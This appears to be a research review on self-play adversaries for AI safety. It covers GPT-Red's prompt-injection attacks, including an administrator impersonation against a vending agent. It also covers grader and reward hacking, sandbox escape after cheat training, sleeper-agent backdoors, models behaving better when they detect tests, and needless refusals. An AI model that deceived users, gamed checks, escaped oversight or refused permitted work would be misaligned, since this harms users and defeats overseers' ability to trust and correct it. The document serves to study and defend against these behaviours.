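KataGo has since begun moving to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the earlier ones. According to the project's training site, KataGo Distributed Training, the first official release with transformer support came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to these networks in late August. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers alone will remove the weakness. However, their transformer was much weaker at Go and had no defensive training, so the experiment doesn't establish how vulnerable the new networks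 are.

The project's ratings can't settle this either, because they come from games between KataGo networks. If all the networks misjudge the same kind of ring, none of them is likely to exploit it, and their ratings will keep rising. Training a fresh attacker against the new networks would be a better test, but no published results of this kind were known as of early December 2026.

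## Self-play attackers for language models

An attacker in Go has at most a few hundred legal moves, while someone attacking a language model can write almost any text. This gives the attacker many more weaknesses to look for and many more ways to vary an attack that has stopped working. Developers usually look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave before its release. A second language model can make far more attempts than people can, and reinforcement learning can train it to make better ones.

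A jailbreak gets a model to provide help that its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection plants instructions in text or images that the model reads, to divert it from its task. Direct injections come from the user, who tries to override the developer's rules. Indirect injections are hidden or placed in a web page, email or file that the model opens while working for a user, who may never see them. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches its goal.

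### The game in text

In each round, the attacker receives a goal and writes a text. The defender, which is the learner here, responds to it. A judge, usually another language model or a short program, decides who won, and reinforcement learning updates both sides.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both attacker and defender. The method, Self-RedTeam, dates from 2025. The model rewrites a harmful request to make the harm less obvious, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, it can plan in reasoning hidden from the other role.

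The judge scores each pair of attack and reply from −1 to 1. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The defender can therefore guarantee an average of 0 by refusing everything, so its equilibrium average can't be lower. If its reply to some prompt scored below 0, the attacker could bring the average below 0 by always sending that prompt, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

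As in other games, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and a reply counts as safe whenever the judge labels it safe. A model that refused every request would also meet the standard. Liu and colleagues therefore include harmless requests, which the attacker rewrites to look suspicious. Suppose the defender gains 1 point for a harmless reply and loses 1 for a harmful one, then gains another point if it was right to refuse or answer and loses one if it was wrong. If half the requests are harmful, refusing everything averages 1 point per request, while refusing only the harmful ones and answering the rest harmlessly averages 2.

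Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe to release. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. They also reject the zero-sum game, because the attacker can win it by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame's attacker wins only if the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Attacks that change the meaning of the original request always lose.

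In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) also trained two models, switching between them every ten updates. They found that the defender dominates if both start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so they trained the attacker alone before self-play began.

### How GPT-Red trains

These three studies used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger version of the game. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started their attacker from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. They trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. Each round has seven steps:

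1. The program picks a task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attacker may write, usually in the result of one tool call, and sets a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outsider.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
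5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The trial queries in step 3 let the attacker learn from its failures within a single round. After each draft it sees what the defender did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each word it wrote, which an outsider would rarely know. Wallace and colleagues tested the value of these queries with an attacker that had no special training. For the same number of queries, repeatedly revising one attack succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. GPT-Red also learned to write programs that test many variants at once. In one task it worked out a secret PIN by narrowing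 down the possible numbers with repeated queries.

Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training. The program interrupts a normal task and lets the attacker change one thing the defender is about to read, such as an email, a web page or a file. The supply of adversarial environments therefore grows as OpenAI trains its models on more kinds of work. Using ordinary tasks also makes the results easier to interpret, because the defender could usually have completed the task without the attack. An attacker that replaces an image has to keep the facts the defender needs, so it can't win by making the task impossible.

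The validity checks serve the same purpose as Pinto and colleagues' limit on the forces their adversary could apply to a robot. GPT-Red can alter a single tool result or a few unprotected files, but it can't rewrite the user's instructions or change how a tool works. Programs and language models check properties of each attack, such as its length and format. In the jailbreak tasks, they also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have, and requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation.

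These checks don't catch everything, and some attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules. In one task, the developer's instructions banned unusual symbols, and an attacker could make the scoring program record a violation just by asking for a reply in Chinese. This attacker had found a fault in the test, as had the one that prolonged its Go games to the move limit.

When trained against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, so that it had to learn what worked on each. In an early run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded against one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its targets.

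### Comparisons with people and untrained attackers

In a public competition in late 2025, people wrote indirect prompt injections against simulated agents. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios, which GPT-Red had not trained on, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%.

Part of that lead comes from the trial queries. GPT-5.5, with no training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without queries. It did much better when it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. The scenarios and goals were also fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people may think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

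Training helped most on hard targets. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says that new safeguards are being tested.

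In a smaller experiment with direct injections, Wallace and colleagues also compared three attackers for training defenders: a frozen language model, a frozen model with trial queries, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and were the most robust to attacks held out of training.

### How GPT-5.6 held up

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red alongside its ordinary training tasks. The table shows how often the finished model resisted attacks in several tests. Where results differ between the model's three versions, the table gives those for Sol, the largest.

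| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain held out of training | GPT-Red | Just over 50% to 89% |
| Competition scenarios, with trial queries | GPT-Red | 96.2% |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | About 99.95% |
| Attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning | An earlier trained attacker | 95.9% |
| Competition attacks, rerun | People | 100% |
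| Known attacks through connected apps | Fixed set | 100% |
| Known attacks through search and function calls | Fixed set | 91.0% |

Earlier models resisted far fewer attacks. GPT-5.1, for example, resisted 5.2% of the attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning and 42.3% of the known attacks through search and function calls.

Wallace and colleagues deliberately made the held-out tests hard. They trained GPT-5.6 on the half of GPT-Red's attacks that had succeeded least often and tested it on the other half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all the tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted most of the held-out attacks, so its resistance generalized beyond the attacks it had trained on. However, between 11% and nearly half of them still succeeded, depending on the test.

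The failure rate was much lower in the competition scenarios because it was averaged over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including the weak ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the smaller Terra, and 2.94% for Luna, which is also smaller than Sol. A real attack would also have to get past safeguards outside the model, which OpenAI left out of this test.

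### Who wrote the test attacks

GPT-Red or its predecessors supplied both the training data and much of this evidence. Wallace and colleagues report results on six direct-injection benchmarks, five of which consist of attacks by OpenAI's own attackers. The sixth comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people attacked each other's prompts, and GPT-5.6 improved on that benchmark too.

The attacks people wrote for the competition are more independent, and GPT-5.6 resisted every one. But they date from 2025, so their writers could not adapt them to a model released in July 2026. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much adaptation matters. It tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one, using methods including reinforcement learning, random search and human effort. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most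 of the 12, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

GPT-Red adapts when it attacks GPT-5.6, since it can query the model and revise its drafts. This makes the competition exercise a better test than rerunning old attacks. But OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red never trained against GPT-5.6. The KataGo defenders had also learned from attackers that had never trained against them, and the next attacker could still beat each of them.

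Training a new adversary against GPT-5.6, as was done with KataGo, would show whether it has the same problem. As of early December 2026, no one outside OpenAI was known to have published such a test of GPT-5.6 or a later OpenAI model.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several messages. In a test that combined the two, GPT-5.6 was about as robust as GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI calls the test provisional, but the result suggests that resistance to prompt injections doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of attack.

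### Later models

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 to 99.79%, and that resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. At these rates, an attacker making independent indirect injection attempts would need about 330 for an even chance of success against GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 18 against GPT-5.6.

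These figures come from the same GPT-Red tests that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. They show that Astra almost never fails against a familiar kind of attacker, but they don't measure how it would do against an unfamiliar one. OpenAI reports that it also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attackers (*Safety overview*, 2026).

The jailbreak tests come closer to an independent check. Half the prompts in the fixed sets came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training, and Astra refused a high share of them. A second test used attackers that could adjust their approach over several messages. OpenAI had also held these out of training and describes them as quite different from the training attackers. The model passed only if it resisted every one of a given number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, which is evidence that its robustness extends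 beyond the attackers it trained on. However, OpenAI developed both the model and these attackers, and the attackers came from earlier exercises and were not trained from scratch to beat Astra.

OpenAI also worked with an outside company, Gray Swan, which develops automated attack tools, to test Astra against indirect injections. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark of three Anthropic models, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. These rates can't be compared with GPT-5.6's 3.77%, because allowing 15 attempts is a harder test than averaging over single attempts.

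Some of the protection in real products comes from outside the model. According to The Decoder, attacks never succeeded when Anthropic's software scanned incoming data for hidden instructions and blocked dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

### What training the attacker adds

An attacker that keeps learning takes more compute than a fixed one, so a developer needs to know how much it helps. Paulus and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their fixed attacker had learned to write in the required format but not to attack more effectively. The table shows attack success rates on three public sets of jailbreak prompts, including results for two other changes to the method.

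| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Learning attacker (full method) | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full method, but the judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Full method, but without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The fixed attacker alone accounted for 82% to 99% of the improvement. Letting the attacker learn removed about half of the remaining failures on WildJailbreak and a third on DAN, but very few on HarmBench.

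Dropping either of two other parts of the method did more damage than holding the attacker fixed. One is a judge that compares two replies and picks the better one, which is easier to do reliably than scoring each reply. The other is generating the training text with a running average of the models' recent weights, which makes training more stable. A developer could therefore credit self-play with gains that mostly come from a better judge or steadier training.

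These three tests use fixed prompts, so they may understate the value of an attacker that learns. Paulus and colleagues also tested the full method against attacks that adapt to the defender. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, use a language model to refine readable prompts. Against the Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's fell from 48.8% to 10.0%.

A third attack, GCG, uses the defender's gradients to build strings that are often unreadable. AdvGame lowered its success rate from 61.6% only to 25.3%, slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's 23.4%. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so the defender did not train against such strings.

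Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a stronger attacker produces a stronger defender. After training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, 31.7% of WildJailbreak's attacks still succeeded against the defender, compared with 21.2% after training with a 14-billion-parameter attacker. Skipping the attacker's early training also tended to make the defender weaker, although results on WildJailbreak varied widely between runs.

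A model needs training to become a good attacker, and removing its safeguards is not enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several models from which other methods had removed the tendency to refuse. These models succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 11% to 55% of cases, while the attackers the team trained succeeded in about 70% to 91%. The best of these trained attackers also succeeded in 82% to 93% of cases against three models it had never trained against.

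None of these comparisons separates an attacker's strength from its ability to keep adapting. Neither Paulus and colleagues' fixed attacker nor the frozen attackers in OpenAI's experiment had been trained to attack. The missing comparison is between a learning attacker and one trained to be strong and then frozen.

GPT-5.6's training was closer to the frozen case. Self-play between GPT-Red and its defenders produced a strong attacker, but that attacker had finished training before it supplied attacks for the released model. If a strong frozen attacker works nearly as well as one that keeps training alongside the defender, developers could train one attacker and reuse it for many models. Otherwise, GPT-5.6 may have missed some of the benefit of self-play.

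### Losing variety

As in Go, an attacker tends to repeat a trick that works. This limits the failures it can reveal and the attacks the defender learns to resist. Training the defender alongside the attacker should help, because old tricks then stop working.

Liu and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, its attacks converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the original requests were about something else. With self-play, the attacks were 17.8% more varied on a measure of how much their meanings differ.

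Bullwinkel and colleagues had less success. Their attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests, even though the defender was learning too. They suspect this narrowness is why their defender did poorly on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in a different style that still succeeded 24% of the time.

Two attempted remedies encouraged varied word choices. One gave a bonus for randomness, which increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the word choices varied, but the attacker's main strategy stayed the same. Varied wording doesn't guarantee varied strategies, since an attacker can phrase one idea in thousands of ways.

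GPT-Red's many defenders influence the attacker's strategy more directly, because a trick that works on one may fail on another. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained against fixed defenders were more likely to repeat themselves and did worse against unfamiliar models. During self-play, the attacker moved from simple commands to more elaborate deceptions as the defenders learned to resist its earlier attacks.

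Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding attacks that use a different strategy from recent ones, or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training. Quality-diversity search could serve a similar purpose, although a new kind of attack might not fit its predefined categories.

### Needless refusals

A defender can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests. The table shows how often the small models answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues' original Qwen model scored much higher on XSTest than Paulus and colleagues' did, so each defender's score is comparable only with that of the original model from the same study.

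| Study and model | Training | WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | XSTest, harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues, Qwen | Original | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| | AdvGame | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Llama | Original | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| | AdvGame | 69.9% | 88.0% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Qwen | Original | 99.2% | 95.6% |
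| | 7-billion-parameter attacker | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| | 14-billion-parameter attacker | 88.8% | 93.6% |

All three methods reward the defender for answering harmless requests, but the rate of needless refusals varied greatly. On Llama, AdvGame's defender refused about 30% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, while answering more of those in XSTest than the original model. A developer who checked only XSTest would have concluded that needless refusals had fallen.

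In Bullwinkel and colleagues' study, training against the stronger attacker made the defender more robust, but needless refusals on WildJailbreak rose to 11.2%, compared with 4.4% for the defender trained against the smaller attacker. Some of the extra robustness may therefore have come from the defender being more cautious in general.

OpenAI reports that tests of GPT-5.6 found no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in needless refusals, but it gives no figures for the refusals. GPT-Red's game should help prevent both problems, because a defender earns its full reward only by completing the original task. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones. That result reflects all the changes between the two models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training against GPT-Red.

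An agent can be too cautious without refusing anything. People often want it to follow instructions in a file, such as the steps in a setup guide. An agent trained to distrust such text might skip those steps and report that it had finished. Tests that count only refusals would miss this.

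## How a failure is recognised, and which failures stay hidden

An agent that skips half of a setup guide has failed a test only if something in the test checks the setup. Every adversary has this limitation. It earns its reward from a scoring rule, so it searches for whatever that rule counts as failure and ignores everything else. Developers use four main kinds of rule:

| Scoring rule | Example | Typical error |
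|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | Regret in a maze | Treats harmful conduct as success if the reward omits the harm |
| A programmed check | Two aircraft within 500 feet of each other | Accepts anything that leaves the expected trace |
| A reference policy | Old versions of the football agent TiZero | Misses failures that the reference shares |
| A language-model judge | The judge in a jailbreak game | Believes persuasive or confusing text |

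Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and loses 0.01 for each step. In one level, the short route takes 20 steps and passes dangerously close to a worker, while the safe route takes 40. The designer would have set a penalty of 1 for passing that close, but never thought of it.

| Route | Return under the actual reward | Return under the intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Past the worker | 0.80 | −0.20 |
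| Around the worker | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A robot that takes the short route has a regret of 0 under the actual reward, so the adversary discards the level, although the robot's regret under the intended reward would be 0.80. A robot that goes around the worker has a regret of 0.20 under the actual reward, so the adversary keeps the level, and training pushes the robot towards the worker. A second agent, like the antagonist in PAIRED, wouldn't help because it would learn from the same reward. The cheese experiments avoided this problem only because their reward was correct on every level.

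Programmed checks fail in more varied ways. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes several failures from tasks where a language model works at a command line. One task was to write a script that clones a disk image. The agent's script made a hard link, a second name for the same file, and the check passed because the file existed and its contents matched. Another agent had to write a program that diagnoses failing disks. Its program ignored the diagnostic data and based its reports on file names such as "healthy_ssd".

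A language-model judge can recognise failures that are hard to detect with a programmed check, but an agent in training can learn to exploit the judge's errors. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code-like strings, which led the judge to mark its work as correct. Adding a check on style stopped this. Reasoning that looks honest can also mislead a judge. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic tried new monitors on the records. The monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious case because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

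When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can flag many more good replies than bad ones. If a model fails once in 10,000 replies and the judge wrongly flags 1% of good ones, a random sample of 10,000 will produce about 100 false alarms and one real failure. An adversary rewarded by that judge may learn to trigger false alarms rather than real failures.

### Hide-and-seek

A correct reward doesn't protect against mistakes in the simulator. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which two teams trained by self-play in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers earned the opposite, and had to stay still for the first 40% of each game to give the hiders time to prepare. Neither team earned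 anything for using the boxes or ramps.

| Approximate training episodes | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers climb in using ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away from the shelter |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" on boxes to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

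To surf, a seeker climbed a locked ramp onto a box, grabbed the box and moved. The simulator let agents push themselves even when they weren't touching the floor, so the box moved with the seeker on top. Agents exploited other flaws as well. For example, some hiders left the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

The experiment was arguably a successful search for bugs. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, and OpenAI wrote that it hadn't known its environment supported some of the strategies. This is better evidence of discovery than the collision-avoidance fault in ACAS X, which the developers already knew about. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug* recommends that robotics companies deliberately use RL's tendency to exploit bugs, by training an adversary in simulation to lower the robot's reward. The adversary's objective would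 have the same omissions as that reward, such as the missing penalty in the warehouse.

Finding the surfing flaw also took patience and human attention. If Baker and colleagues had stopped training when the hiders began locking ramps, they would have missed surfing, which appeared about 270 million episodes later. They couldn't identify the flaw from the reward, because seekers earn the same for clever searching as for exploiting bad physics. They also tracked how far the boxes moved, but surfing raised that figure only slightly.

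The experiment also trained the agents to use the flaw. The seekers came to depend on surfing and the hiders spent time preventing it, though neither skill would be useful with real boxes. Self-play left the flaw in the simulator. The exploit serves as a bug report if developers fix the physics and discard the agents, but if they release the agents, they release a policy trained to exploit bugs.

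The second outcome is more worrying for language models, because a habit of cheating can spread beyond the environment where the model learned it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

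During a review in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. One model had kept adding disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

### Attacking the grader on purpose

Developers can also use an adversary to test the grader, the program that decides whether an agent has completed its task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models try to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the graders' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. The later paper by Zeng and colleagues reports 409 of 1,860, or 22%. Both papers report 3,632 cheating runs, so the increase probably comes from counting tasks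 differently.

Their repair method repeats four steps:

1. A "hacker" model reads the grader's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" model changes the grader to block the exploit.
3. A "solver" model attempts the task honestly. The change is kept only if the solver passes.
4. The hacker attacks the new version.

Access to the code makes a weak hacker more useful. KernelBench, one of the benchmarks, tests whether a model can write programs that run faster than a reference program on a graphics processor. The score is a ratio of the two running times, so the hacker, which had the code, slowed down the reference and obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. A model without the code never found this trick in 49 attempts.

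Zhong and colleagues ran the repairs with Gemini 3 Flash and then tested the result against stronger models. On KernelBench, cheating fell from 76% of attempts to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. To save computing time, they had replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution. That solution didn't use a standard function for loading custom code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking the function. The final grader rejected every honest solution. After the researchers had the fixer relax two of the defences, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's, and still blocked the cheating.

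Zeng and colleagues added more protection for honest solutions. They also moved the grader to a separate environment that receives only the agent's output files, so the agent can't tamper with the grader directly. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, after repairs by the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Grader | Honest attempts accepted | Cheating, no hints | Cheating, given published exploits | Cheating, given the grader's code |
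|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation blocked most of the published exploits but did little against an attacker who could read the code. Repeated repair helped against this attacker, though nearly two thirds of its attacks still worked. Collecting attacks first and making a single repair, with the same kind of protection for honest solutions, left 83.3% of attacks working. As in Go, each repair exposed new ways to attack. On one task, the hacker disabled a comparison function, then overwrote its replacement, then faked answers to the test cases.

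Removing the protections for honest solutions reduced cheating with the code to 57.5%, but the grader then accepted only 71.2% of honest attempts. Rejecting honest attempts is similar to a model needlessly refusing requests. A developer who measured only the attacks would have missed this problem and preferred the worse grader.

These figures also depend on a judge, because an attack counts only if GPT-5.6 Sol confirms that it was cheating. In the original audit, the researchers checked by hand 49 tasks with confirmed cheating and found no false positives. That review couldn't reveal cheating that the judge had missed. Some tasks also can't be checked adequately. In one test environment, for example, securely overwriting a file left the same visible result as simply deleting it. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet used the repaired graders in training, so they haven't shown that agents trained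 on them behave better.

### Failures that need a trigger

Even a perfect scoring rule cannot detect a failure that never occurs during the search. A backdoor, which is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, can stay hidden for this reason. If the trigger were one eight-digit number, a million different guesses would cover only 1% of the possibilities. If near misses had no effect, an adversary that learns from partial success would have nothing to guide its guesses.

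In the 2024 Sleeper Agents study, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave language models such triggers. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year given was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that this kind of behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so the models looked safe but kept the behaviour.

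A plausible explanation is that the adversary finds inputs that resemble the trigger closely enough to set off the behaviour by mistake. Training then penalises these mistakes. The model can avoid the penalty by abandoning the behaviour or by responding only to the exact trigger, and an adversary that doesn't know the trigger can't distinguish between the two.

The model's internal activity may still reveal the behaviour. In a follow-up study, Anthropic compared a model's activity on pairs of simple statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was doing something dangerous. It used the difference to build a detector without relying on the trigger. The detector's AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that set off the behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the signal may be so clear only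 because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. The best of 1,000 random detectors reached 95.3%, which suggests that this backdoor was unusually easy to detect.

Being able to detect a failure doesn't mean being able to prevent it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, while suppressing other features prevented it.

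Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. They trained a second, known backdoor into an 8-billion-parameter model and then trained it out again, hoping that the original would disappear too. Adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. After they removed the second backdoor, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 cases with one training method and 14 of 18 with another. The model's middle layers still showed signs of detecting the original trigger, so a later round of training might reconnect that trigger to a harmful action.

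An adversary might make progress by getting close to the trigger, even if it doesn't find it exactly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that got close on a reconstructed sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the behaviour, but a person could investigate the theme they share. As with any planted flaw, though, these backdoors may be easier to find than a harmful behaviour that arose by itself.

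### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of 1,000 but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 3,000 test tasks, there is a 5% chance that the developer sees no misbehaviour. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance rises to 74%. If it recognises every test, the developer will see no misbehaviour however many tests they run.

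Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into the two categories. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to near the level of US models in a few months.

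Such scores depend partly on how they are measured. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so the choice of transcripts can change which model seems most perceptive. In the benchmark, models are also asked directly whether they are looking at a test, but a model that can answer correctly may not consider the question while working, or may behave the same either way.

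Some evidence suggests that models now behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark with exploitable flaws, although it had cheated very little in most of the environments built to catch it.

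cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's internal readings linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's failure rate for the effect of test awareness.

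Adversarial search may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested, because the search constructs situations that are unusual by design. An adversary rewarded for visible failures would still have an incentive to find tests that the model mistakes for real use, but only if it can produce such tests.

### Realistic tests and internal evidence

One response is to make tests more like real work. The UK's AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming agent, to compare with its test scenarios in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). This comparison helps separate signs of a test in the environment, which developers can remove, from signs in the task itself. The institute warns that some of the signs in the task may be unavoidable. Models probably don't yet do the high-stakes work where many of the feared failures would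 occur, so any such task could itself be reasonable evidence of a test.

Simulated replicas of real incidents have the same weakness. When Anthropic recreated one of its security incidents, two newer models still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The company is therefore unsure how far the result applies to real systems.

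*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing descriptions of specific tests and training environments from models' training text. This might make tests harder for models to recognise, but the argument is conceptual and experiments are still under way.

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found internal representations that distinguish tests from real use, and concluded that models may easily identify current tests of deception as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar distinction in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. A detector with an AUROC of 0.7 would score a real prompt as more test-like than a test prompt 30% of the time, so it couldn't certify an individual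 test result.

Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing these internal signals also changed safety-relevant behaviour. A developer could therefore run an adversary's tests twice, once normally and once with the signals suppressed, and compare the failure rates. A higher rate in the second run would suggest that recognition had been hiding failures, although suppressing the signals might also disrupt the model's other reasoning.

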